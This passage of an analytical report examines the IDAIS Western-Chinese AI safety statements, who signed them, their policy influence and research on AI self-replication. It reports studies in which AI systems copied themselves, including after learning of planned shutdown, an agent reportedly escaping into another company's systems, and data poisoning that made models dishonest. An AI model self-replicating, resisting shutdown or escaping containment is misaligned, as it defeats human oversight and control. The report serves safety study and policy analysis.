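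It does limit what others can infer. The announcement of the Venice statement is headed "Western and Chinese scientists", without a qualifier, and a reader could easily take the signatories to speak for their profession. The organisers also aim to build a shared understanding of the risks, and there was less of it to build if the guests largely agreed before they arrived. The organisers have not published evidence that participants changed their minds, such as answers to a questionnaire given before and after the meeting.

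### People who signed again

Many of the same people signed more than one of the five statements, so together the statements are weaker evidence than if five separate groups had written them. The number and share of repeat signatories also grew. In Beijing, 11 of the 24 signatories (46%) had signed at Oxford. In Venice, 16 of the 31 (52%) had signed an earlier statement, and in Shanghai 21 of the 32 (66%) had.

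Fourteen people signed three or more of the first four statements. They make up a quarter of the signatories and supplied 48 of the 106 signatures.

| Statements signed, Oxford to Shanghai | Working in China | Working elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Andrew Yao | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave, Fynn Heide |
| Three | Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, HongJiang Zhang, Fu Ying, Xue Lan | Geoffrey Hinton, Robert Trager, Xin Chen |

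Two of the six people who signed all four statements, Gleave and Heide, are organisers. Fu Ying is a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Xue Lan is a governance scholar at Tsinghua, and Trager directs the Oxford institute that co-hosted the London meeting. Yao, Bengio and Russell also signed in London, so they have signed all five statements.

Several members of this core also work together elsewhere. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also contributed. All four sat on the steering committee in Singapore with Xue, Song, Tegmark and Tse. Some ties are older than IDAIS. TechNode mentions a 2020 article on cross-cultural cooperation that Zeng co-wrote with its lead author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who signed in Shanghai. A concern that appears in an IDAIS statement, the safety report and the Singapore document may therefore come largely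 from one set of colleagues rather than three independent sources.

An advantage of repeated contact is that people who have argued with one another for two and a half years are more likely to know what the others mean by "deception" or "control", which is the first of Miller's conditions for a consensus based on knowledge. A second signature from the same person doesn't add another scientist's opinion, but it is still informative when the text makes a new claim. For example, the statement Bengio signed in Shanghai included a sentence about existing systems that nobody had asked him to endorse at Oxford.

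Signing one statement does not commit a person to signing later ones. Six of the 19 Oxford signatories, including Grosse and the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, are not on the next three lists. All six work outside China, while all four Chinese signatories from Oxford signed again. The six may simply have been busy or wanted to make room for others.

The newcomers provide the most independent evidence, since they had no earlier IDAIS signature to stay consistent with. There were 11 in Shanghai. Three of them, Tse, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Dan Hendrycks, had signed the extinction statement, and Hendrycks runs the organisation that published it. Two more, Xu Wei and Fu Jie, worked for the institutes that co-hosted the meeting. The other six were Eitel, Zhu Yibo, Gao Qiqi and Xudong Pan of Fudan University, and Wei Kai and Hu Naying of a Chinese state research academy for telecommunications.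 Five of the six work in China, and Pan is the only one whose main job is scientific research.

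## Personal signatures and official positions

Two of the newcomers in Shanghai, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Their signatures could mean that two specialists believe some AI systems undermine their creators' control, that the ministry believes it, or only that the ministry saw no harm in their signing. Which reading is right depends partly on whether they signed in a personal or an official capacity.

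### What a personal signature commits a person to

People who sign in a personal capacity put their own reputations behind a text, but their employers don't have to follow it and may contradict it. Guest and colleagues warned that if an organisation does something that conflicts with what its employee said at a dialogue, the other participants may lose confidence in that person. Organisers should therefore make sure everyone understands how little influence some participants have at home.

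Zhipu AI is an example of how personal and institutional signatures differ. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, the company itself signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul two months later. Signatories promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Outsiders can now ask Zhipu AI for its thresholds, but they can't use Zhang's signature to hold the company to the red lines. The company's signature, however, reveals little about what anyone there believes, since a company may sign to reassure its customers or regulators.

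The IDAIS participants signed only as individuals, which weakens their statements as evidence about policy more than as evidence of shared belief. Officials can endorse a position on their government's behalf without believing it. China and the United States already share one official position, since both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. A personal signature is better evidence of what a scientist believes than an official one, provided that the scientist was free to refuse.

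IDAIS doesn't specify in its signature lists or in the London statement the capacity in which people signed. The organisers of a similar meeting in Singapore in 2025 printed a line saying that contributors spoke as individuals and did not necessarily reflect their organisations' views. The main reason to read the IDAIS signatures as personal is that people conventionally take part in Track II talks as individuals. Guest and colleagues adopted this convention in their guide, and Fynn Heide, who co-wrote it, presumably had the same convention in mind for the dialogues.

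IDAIS prints job titles beside almost every name on its published lists, which makes it easy to forget that the signatures are personal. Tsinghua University also announced that "Tsinghua experts" had signed the London declaration. The university itself did not sign, but readers could easily mistake the announcement's headline for an official endorsement.

IDAIS gives no reason for listing Fu Ying and three other signatories without a post. They may have wanted to stress that they signed for themselves, or their employers may have asked not to be listed. The other three work outside China, so the practice is not specific to China.

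### Signatories close to the state

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Fu Ying, the former vice minister, as one of the highest-ranking women in the foreign ministry's history and the current head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. As a former official, she can speak more freely than a serving one, but people will still assume she knows what the government would accept.

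Wei and Hu are closer to rule-making. Both also chair groups within the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that the same ministry guides. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed the alliance's safety commitments. None of these three appears on the IDAIS lists, so IDAIS may be connected to China's largest developers more through officials like Wei and Hu than through the companies' own staff.

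Some of the officials come from Singapore. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, is an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Another official from Ong's agency, Lee Wan Sie, sits with the four IDAIS conveners on the steering committee for the Singapore AI Safety Institute's research priorities. Serving officials can sign personally, so these signatures don't commit Singapore to anything. But an official would be unlikely to sign something the government strongly opposed, so the signatures suggest that Singapore's government was comfortable with the texts.

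Scientists and officials are also not clearly separate at Chinese universities, so the extent to which academics with government ties speak in a personal capacity varies. Singer and colleagues observe that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that academics are among the main channels through which policy ideas reach the leadership. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants in safety dialogues to have closer government connections than American participants, and warned that this might limit what they could say. According to DigiChina, China's delegation to the Bletchley summit consisted of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology.

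### Sincere belief and official tolerance

The Chinese signatories may have been sincere, because they had something to lose by signing. Singer and colleagues describe the Chinese experts who worry about catastrophic AI risk as a minority in a policy debate focused on development and competitiveness. Calling for mandatory registration and emergency shutdowns does not help the government towards its main goal. Andrew Yao has also gone further at home than IDAIS has in its statements. The Oxford signatories wrote only that AI "may" pose an existential risk, but at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", and added that there was no question about it.

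A less flattering explanation is that the Chinese authorities tolerate the statements because they find them useful. Singer and colleagues think the government backs Chinese experts' work with foreign safety institutes mainly because it wants a place in global governance. The statements might not alarm a Chinese official, because the IDAIS signatories call for cooperation, describe AI safety as a global public good and don't accuse any government by name.

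Yao may believe every word, and the state may still find his words convenient. Official tolerance mainly affects whose beliefs outsiders see, since an equally worried scientist who blamed Chinese policy would be less likely to appear on the lists. Official usefulness also explains some sentences better than others. A government that wants to look cooperative gains from a call for joint research, but it has no obvious need for its scientists to declare that existing AI systems tend to undermine their creators' control. If usefulness to the state were the whole explanation, a milder Shanghai statement would have been enough.

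A better test is whether Chinese scientists signed anything that conflicts with Chinese interests. The clearest example is the London statement's passage on open-weight models. According to the text that Tsinghua AIR reproduces, the signatories called the release of such models irreversible and wanted governments and developers to delay it when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. Many of the leading developers of open models are Chinese. Fu Ying had defended the safety of these models in a newspaper article in February 2025, openly disagreeing with Yoshua Bengio, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the London statement anyway. Signing can't have been very risky, because their university publicised the statement and the signatories did not ask for a ban on open models. But someone who only repeated the official line would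 probably have left the passage out.

Some of the risks to scientists come from abroad. Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that researchers should be able to talk without fearing that travel or academic exchanges will become harder for them later. By June 2025 the United States had put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. Academy staff had signed each of the first three IDAIS statements, but none signed in Shanghai that July. The listing may have discouraged them, or the organisers may have invited more people from the new Chinese hosts.

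### Competition to define the risk

An associate professor at the centre Fu Ying leads has argued more generally against taking declarations of shared risk at face value. The article appeared in China Daily (2025) in September 2025, and the Inquirer reprinted it as *AI's greatest risk*. The professor observes that experts at one conference after another agree that AI threatens everyone, but their countries then go back to competing, and argues that this happens because countries now also compete over how to define the risk.

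People could measure the blast, radiation and fallout of nuclear weapons before designing rules for them, the argument goes, but nobody can yet prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines. Each power therefore promotes the definition that suits it, and the winner gets to present its own as the scientific consensus. Americans stress existential risks from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans stress ethics and trustworthy AI, where they can build on their experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

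If this is right, a joint statement may be the result of a successful negotiation over vocabulary. The Oxford statement contains both the supposedly American terms, "frontier AI" and "existential risk", and the supposedly Chinese term. Each side could have accepted the other's wording in exchange for including its own.

The history of the phrase "global public good" doesn't fit this explanation well. CHAI's Chinese version of the Oxford statement replaced it with "common interest". Participants who had fought for their government's preferred phrase would hardly have accepted that change in the version their government was most likely to read. Xue Lan led the drafting of a report by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good, but it came out in July 2024, nine months after the Oxford meeting. The Chinese institutions may have taken the phrase from the dialogues,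 or both groups may have taken it from economics.

Countries can emphasise different dangers for selfish reasons and those dangers can all still be real, so the argument is also too quick to infer from countries' interests that the dangers are invented. The author accepts that others have genuine concerns and wants cooperation to continue, but thinks a single framework is neither achievable nor necessary. He or she recommends that different models of governance compete and be judged by how well they work in practice.

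*Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), from Chatham House, takes a more hopeful view. It argues that governments cannot keep politics out of their efforts, even when they share a goal, but that exchanges led by scientists have depoliticised discussions of safety in AI and other fields. This is plausible for technical questions on which scientists accept the same evidence, but less convincing when governments help decide which scientists may attend.

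### Employers, funders and causes in the West

Western signatories have interests too. Sam Bowman works at Anthropic, and a company with a large safety team could produce the safety cases demanded in Venice more easily than a small competitor. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety and advises the AI companies xAI and Scale AI. Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. If advanced AI proved easy to control, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute would lose much of their purpose.

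As with the Chinese signatories, having an interest in a belief doesn't show that someone holds it insincerely. People who fear AI are more likely to found or join organisations that warn about it, so the belief may well have come before the job. But the interest does make these signatories' agreement less surprising. A reader who discounts Wei's signature because of Wei's employer has a similar reason to discount Hendrycks's.

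The dialogues' funding can also look political. The Packard Foundation classifies its 2026 grant for them under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". A Chinese official might find that heading as political as an American senator would find a research academy under a Chinese ministry.

American scientists can criticise their government in public at much less personal risk than Chinese scientists can, and in 2025 some of them disagreed with its position on AI safety. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". In April, by contrast, the leaders of China's Communist Party held a study session whose official summary included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. When the Shanghai signatories issued their warning in July, the Americans among them were further from their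 government's stated position than the Chinese were from theirs. How much a scientist risks by signing therefore depends on who is in power as well as on the political system.

### Soviet scientists at Pugwash

The Pugwash Conferences are the favourite precedent of IDAIS supporters. Noema credits the conferences with influencing several arms control treaties and describes the IDAIS scientists as similarly "disinterested". In the 1955 appeal that led to Pugwash, Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell asked people to meet as human beings, not as members of a nation. According to Scientific Russia, the Pugwash organisers invited everyone in person, and participants never claimed to represent their countries.

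Soviet scientists could accept such an invitation only if their government let them. Rotblat (2001), a founder of the conferences, recalled that communication with Soviet colleagues had been impossible under Stalin and that preparations for a meeting began soon after he died in 1953. Scientific Russia names four Soviet participants at the first conference, in 1957, including Vladimir Pavlichenko, an administrator from the leadership of the Academy of Sciences. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov write in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain* that Soviet attendance at international conferences in the mid-1950s began with a few scientists and soon took on an "official and strategic character".

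The early Soviet members had official approval but were not mere spokesmen. Lüscher's *Party, Peers, Publicity* describes them as having "overlapping loyalties", which probably describes Chinese participants in IDAIS better than either complete independence or obedience. Americans also had official ties. Among the members of a related Soviet-American disarmament group, the National Security Archive lists Henry Kissinger as a Harvard professor and White House consultant, and Mikhail Millionshchikov as a leader of the Soviet Academy and chairman of the Soviet Pugwash committee.

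Scientists attended the Pugwash conferences in a personal capacity, but this did not keep politics out of the conferences' statements. *Confronting the German Problem* (Kraft 2020) shows that when Pugwash turned to European security, its statements began to criticise the Western alliance sharply. Western scientists could have had their own objections to the alliance, so this alone doesn't prove that Moscow was directing the statements. But an outsider could no longer tell whether they reflected shared analysis or successful Soviet persuasion. According to Guest and colleagues, the Johnson administration avoided contact with Pugwash because it feared opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges.

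Governments also influenced which dissenters could speak at the conferences. The physicist Andrei Sakharov wanted scientists to apply the same standards to both superpowers and defend persecuted colleagues, but he had to make this case to Pugwash by letter. Anyone who judged Soviet scientific opinion by the official participants would have missed his views.

Pugwash has continued for almost seventy years, which shows that unofficial contact between rivals can last. It is weaker evidence of lasting agreement on facts. Because participants did not commit their governments to anything, they could change the subject, soften their wording or disagree in private and still meet again the next year.

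### The Geneva experts of 1958

In the summer of 1958, scientists from the two blocs met in Geneva as members of official delegations. President Dwight Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had agreed to hold a technical conference on whether each side could detect the other's nuclear tests. Delegates came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania on the other. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories led the Western experts, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet ones. The Soviet delegation also included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

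After seven weeks, the experts agreed on a design for a monitoring system with 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten on ships. Inspectors would visit the sites of suspicious events. The experts expected the system to identify underground explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban, and talks opened in Geneva that October.

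The system was weakest on underground tests. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it outwards in some directions and pulls it inwards in others, so the first movement a seismograph records can help distinguish the two. The experts had predicted how well this would work largely from one American underground explosion, the Rainier test of 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more. The signals were weaker than the experts had expected, and the first movement was harder to read. American scientists now thought the system would work reliably only above about twenty kilotons.

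In January 1959 the United States presented the new data. The Soviet side wanted to keep the 1958 report as the basis for negotiations and resisted reopening it. When experts from both sides met again at the end of that year, they could not agree on what the data meant, and Eisenhower accused the Soviet experts of following political guidance. The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

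Because the delegates represented their governments, the first agreement was specific and had immediate effect, but it was also hard to revise once the report had become a negotiating position. A Soviet scientist who accepted the American data would have helped the United States argue for more inspections, and an American who doubted the data would have weakened their own government's case. The official record alone is therefore not enough to tell what the individual delegates believed in 1959.

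Geneva also weakens the contrast that the *China Daily* article draws between AI and nuclear weapons. Experts from the two blocs disagreed about seismic waves once national interests were at stake, even though the waves can be measured. But the question had a right answer, and better instruments could bring scientists closer to it.

IDAIS participants, like those at Pugwash, take part as individuals, but their London statement resembles the Geneva report in containing claims that new data could overturn. This combination could help show what the signatories believe. Because they aren't defending an official negotiating position, they can admit a mistake more easily than Fedorov or Fisk could. If the forecast about cyberattacks fails in 2027 and Chinese and Western signatories revise it in the same way, that would be better evidence of shared standards than the original signatures. If they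 divide by country, that would suggest the London agreement was shallower than it looked.

### China's AI safety network

The clearest institutional result backed by IDAIS signatories is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched at an event alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues describe it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and other countries. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT.

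Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi were leading figures in building it. Fu Ying is not listed on its website, but she announced it in Paris and in a newspaper article. All four had signed the Venice statement five months earlier, and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the launch.

A document from the launch contains the best textual evidence of a link. Its English version repeats the Venice signatories' call for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds, here for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version is even closer on consensus, because it also includes the Venice statement's word "further" (进一步), but it is weaker on thresholds, calling only for early warning about dangerous systems. The overlap is too close to be an accident, but it mostly shows that people who signed the Venice statement used its ideas in the launch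 document.

Fu Ying said that CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry provided it or how close the connection was. As of June 2025, the network appeared to have no separate staff or budget and did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Its name lists safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that the difference may be meant to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development as the priority at home.

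IDAIS was also not the only possible inspiration for the network. In their history of it, Singer and colleagues give a larger role to the British and American institutes, which showed Chinese experts what kind of body they would need to take part in international discussions. They also mention a panel at a Beijing Academy of AI conference in June 2024, where several Chinese speakers responded to comments by Tegmark by welcoming the idea of a Chinese institute. They describe the Oxford meeting as one of several events that drew Chinese experts into the international debate. IDAIS probably helped by building relationships, but China might well have founded a similar network without it.

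### Tracing influence on Chinese policy

*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes Ya-Qin Zhang's claim, made in September 2024, that governments had drawn on the statements. By then, only the Oxford and Beijing statements had been public long enough to influence governments. China had published its Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, the last day of the Oxford meeting and eleven days before the Oxford statement came out. Diplomats had almost no time to use the Oxford statement before the Bletchley Declaration came out a day later.

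The best candidate is the Communist Party leadership's July 2024 decision to establish a system for supervising AI safety. But the official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, which are not the main concerns of the IDAIS statements. Zhang may have known of internal documents that cite IDAIS, but the public record doesn't confirm the claim.

Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 looks like stronger evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes him in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as calling for measures to "forestall loss of control". The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), does not include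 these words, but it includes his demand that AI remain "always under human control". This is now the position of China's head of state, however much or little the scientists influenced it.

Most of the relevant wording is older than IDAIS or has another possible source.

| Idea | In the IDAIS statements | In Chinese official or semi-official texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control | Shanghai, July 2025 | Science ministry's ethical norms, 2021; Xi, July 2026 |
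| Systems for risk warning and emergency response | Venice, September 2024 | Speech to the UN Security Council, July 2023; Party leaders' study session, April 2025; Xi, July 2026 |
| Scientific consensus on risks and red lines | Venice, September 2024 | CnAISDA launch document, February 2025 |
| AI safety as a global public good | Oxford, October 2023, in English only; Venice, September 2024 | Report by several Chinese institutions, July 2024 |

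The phrase "always under human control" appeared in almost the same form in the 2021 norms, two years before the first dialogue. China's ambassador to the United Nations had also warned in July 2023 that AI might become a "runaway wild horse". Officials were already using this language, so they could have written Xi's speech without IDAIS. The speech also mentioned "international public goods", by which Xi meant things China provides to other countries, whereas the scientists meant that everyone benefits when AI is safe.

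Distinctive proposals would be better evidence than general phrases. If China required developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, or adopted all five Beijing red lines in the same form, the match with IDAIS would be hard to dismiss as coincidence. The ministry's summary of Xi's speech contains no such requirement and does not mention IDAIS. The closest match is a warning that AI might replicate itself beyond human control, in an AI safety framework that Chinese authorities updated in September 2025. This resembles the first Beijing red line, but American companies and researchers had expressed the same fear.

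Some signatories may have influenced policy before they attended IDAIS. Xue chaired the advisory body that published the 2021 norms, and Fu Ying led work in 2019 on a set of AI principles that called for AI to be controllable. IDAIS can therefore look like the source of ideas that they brought with them. Their earlier work also means that they hadn't simply adopted a Western concern at the dialogues in Beijing or Venice.

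Historians have had better evidence about the Pugwash conferences. One contributor to ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, used the archives of the Soviet Academy, the Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry to study how the conferences affected Soviet policy. Similar records could show whether a Chinese official cited an IDAIS statement, who supplied it and whether it changed a draft.

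### The talks of 2026

In May 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, two years after the previous official talks. Xiao, deputy director of the centre Fu Ying leads, recommended beginning with misuse by non-state actors, including cyberattacks and biological threats. These were the subjects of the London statement in April. Xiao wrote that groups of experts, including IDAIS, were already discussing many of the technical questions, and that the main obstacles were political.

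IDAIS is therefore a plausible source of ideas for the talks, but not the only one. The Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of Track II discussions on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019, four years before IDAIS began. Events also gave both governments their own reasons to consider such ideas. Xiao describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which contained it with the help of a Chinese model. An official who had read about that incident could see the value of an emergency contact without a scientists' declaration.

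Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, expected the first dedicated talks in mid-September. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American side announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit that month. The Venice signatories had recommended incident reporting, but rival powers have used emergency channels since the Cold War, so the similarity is weak evidence of a link between their recommendation and the announcement.

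Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said AI should remain "always under human control", repeating the wording of its 2021 norms.

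## Whether researchers in China and the West test the agreed risks alike

The IDAIS statements contain little evidence of whether the signatories share what Haas called tests of validity. Research papers contain much more, because researchers have to explain what they measured and what they counted as success.

Self-replication is a good case for comparison. The Beijing signatories said no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and research groups in China and Britain have since tested how close AI systems are to having this ability.

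### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and three colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published their first study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each one to a scaffold, a program that lets a model plan and run commands on a computer, and told the model to replicate itself on the same machine. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate, running copy that could do everything the original could. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. Neither model ever refused. In one failed trial, a system trying to clear an obstacle shut down the process running its own model.

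The researchers concluded that AI systems had already crossed the red line. They warned that such systems might eventually "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings". British and American testers had been more reassuring, which doesn't fit the *China Daily* article's claim that existential risk is mainly an American concern.

The second, larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models from American, European, Emirati and Chinese developers. This time the system had to log in to a separate virtual machine and run the copy there, using login details the researchers supplied. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, from Mistral and Alibaba, succeeded in 70% of trials, and an Alibaba model small enough to run on a mid-range personal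 computer succeeded in 30%.

A system with a one-in-four chance of success in each trial would still fail all ten about 6% of the time, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may have had the ability too. Systems that scored higher on a broad benchmark of general ability also tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.69 between score and success rate.

Pan signed the Shanghai statement four months after the second study, having already published experimental evidence of a related danger. This research is much better evidence of Pan's beliefs than the signature alone. But the research was not independent of the wider debate about red lines, because Pan and colleagues justified their choice of topic partly by noting that international consensus statements list self-replication as a red line.

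### RepliBench

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built RepliBench, a benchmark that measures the skills a system would need to replicate itself across the internet. The 2025 paper that introduced it covered five leading models, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

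The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights (its parameters) and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. Models did best at acquiring money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and maintaining access. The institute concluded that the models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions.

| | Pan and colleagues, 2025 | AI Security Institute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
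| What counted as success | A complete, separate, working copy | Completing individual tasks that replication would require |
| Models | 32 open-weight models | Leading open-weight and closed models |
| Access to another machine | Researchers supplied the login details | Obtaining computing power was part of the test |
| Main result | 11 of 32 systems made a copy | Best success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% |
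| Conclusion | Some AI systems can already replicate themselves | Models have some of the skills but would probably fail in real conditions |

### Why the verdicts differ

Both results can be right. The Fudan team tested the whole process of making a copy but made one difficult step much easier by giving the model the login details. The British team included harder steps but tested them separately. A model that can do each step more than half the time may still rarely complete the whole sequence. If replication had four steps and a model had an independent 60% chance of passing each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

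The two teams also focused on different models. A system that depends on a model on OpenAI's servers cannot copy that model, so the Fudan team used only models it could run itself. The team noted that these models ranked below OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.0 on public leaderboards, yet both companies had reported little risk of replication. It suspected that the companies' tests had missed some of what their models could do, but it could not check this because the companies had not published enough detail about their scaffolds. The Fudan team published its own so that others could repeat the work.

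A harder disagreement is over what the red line forbids. In the main Fudan experiments, people told the systems to copy themselves, which is arguably a form of approval. A strict reader of the Beijing rule could object that copying on request does not show that a system would copy itself without permission. Another reader could reply that the rule is about ability, and that a system that needs an instruction but no help can already do what the rule forbids.

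The AI Security Institute defines self-replication as copying without an explicit prompt, and reported that there was not yet evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. Yet Pan and colleagues had described cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being explicitly told to. They had built the scenario to see whether this would happen. Whether the copying was spontaneous depends on how much an artificial scenario may encourage it, and scientists could sign the same red line without agreeing on that.

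### A review and newer experiments

Outside reviewers have rated the quality of both studies. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered enough of that thing and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They gave the second Fudan study and the RepliBench paper the same ratings, "reasonable" on the first question and "proceed with caution" on the other two. They called the two complementary, with one testing breadth and the other depth.

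A team based in the West found a Chinese study and a British one equally sound, which is some evidence that Chinese and Western researchers have similar standards. The reviewers classified the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies had conflicting results. They judged loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence supports it but has serious limitations. The rating isn't an estimate of probability. Some of the reviewers work for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, but a biased verdict would probably have been less moderate.

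They only assessed studies found by August 2025, and newer work has narrowed the gap. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the American non-profit Palisade Research, reports that AI agents broke into computers and set up working copies of themselves, and that a copy could then do the same to another computer. The researchers agree with much of what each side found. They accept that the Fudan team had already demonstrated replication in systems that were given access to the target, and they write that, until recently, leading models could not complete every step.

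If Uuk and colleagues rated the Palisade study as highly as the Fudan one, positive studies would outnumber negative ones two to one, which could raise their verdict on replication to "weakly plausible". But the Palisade result doesn't show that copies would survive once defenders started looking for them.

Researchers have also begun to test propensity. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes tests of 21 AI agents in realistic work settings that did not rely on direct instructions to replicate. The risk was widespread but varied greatly with context, which helps explain how two careful teams could get different answers from different scenarios.

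### The Shanghai laboratory's red and yellow lines

Researchers within Shanghai also disagree about self-replication. In July 2025, the month of the fourth IDAIS meeting, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework written with Concordia AI. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework to 18 models, eight of them Chinese, and put each in a green, yellow or red zone for most kinds of risk. Developers can release a green model as usual and keep monitoring it. They must strengthen the safeguards on a yellow model and control its release. For a red model, they must suspend development or deployment until they have dealt with the risk.

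| Risk the laboratory assessed | Related Beijing red line | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Self-improvement | All green |
| Self-replication | Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Deception | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Assisting weapon development | Could not rule out yellow for most models |
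| Persuasion and manipulation | None | Mostly yellow |
| Collusion between AI systems | None | No zone assigned |

The laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line, seven months after the Fudan team reported that two had. One of those two, Qwen2.5 72B, was among the 18 models the laboratory tested. The laboratory defined self-replication much as the Fudan team did, as deploying a complete working copy on other machines without human supervision, but it reserved the red zone for intolerable risk. The researchers don't divide by country on this question, since the laboratory's verdict is closer to the British institute's than to Fudan's, and Palisade's researchers in America are closer to Fudan.

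The Shanghai signatories claimed that some AI systems already tend to undermine their creators' control. The laboratory's results are compatible with that claim, since some models were in the yellow zone for deception and replication. But most models were still green, which a reader would not learn from the organisers' summary of the statement.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February with 13 newer models, eight from Chinese companies and five from American ones. It covered five of the seven areas again, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion, and added a test of self-replication by systems repeatedly threatened with termination. On deception, the researchers found that contaminating only 1–5% of the training data could make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. Western researchers had earlier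 shown that training a model on a narrow bad habit can have much broader effects, so the Shanghai team was studying a mechanism that both communities recognise.

Shanghai AI Lab also uses Western tools. It ran some of its tests with Inspect, the British institute's open-source evaluation software, and measured hacking ability with CyBench, an American benchmark. Shared tools help with Miller's first condition, social calibration, because a score means roughly the same thing in both countries. But they also make the two countries' results less independent, because if a benchmark fails to detect a dangerous skill, researchers in both Shanghai and London will miss it.

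### Thresholds in Chinese and Western frameworks

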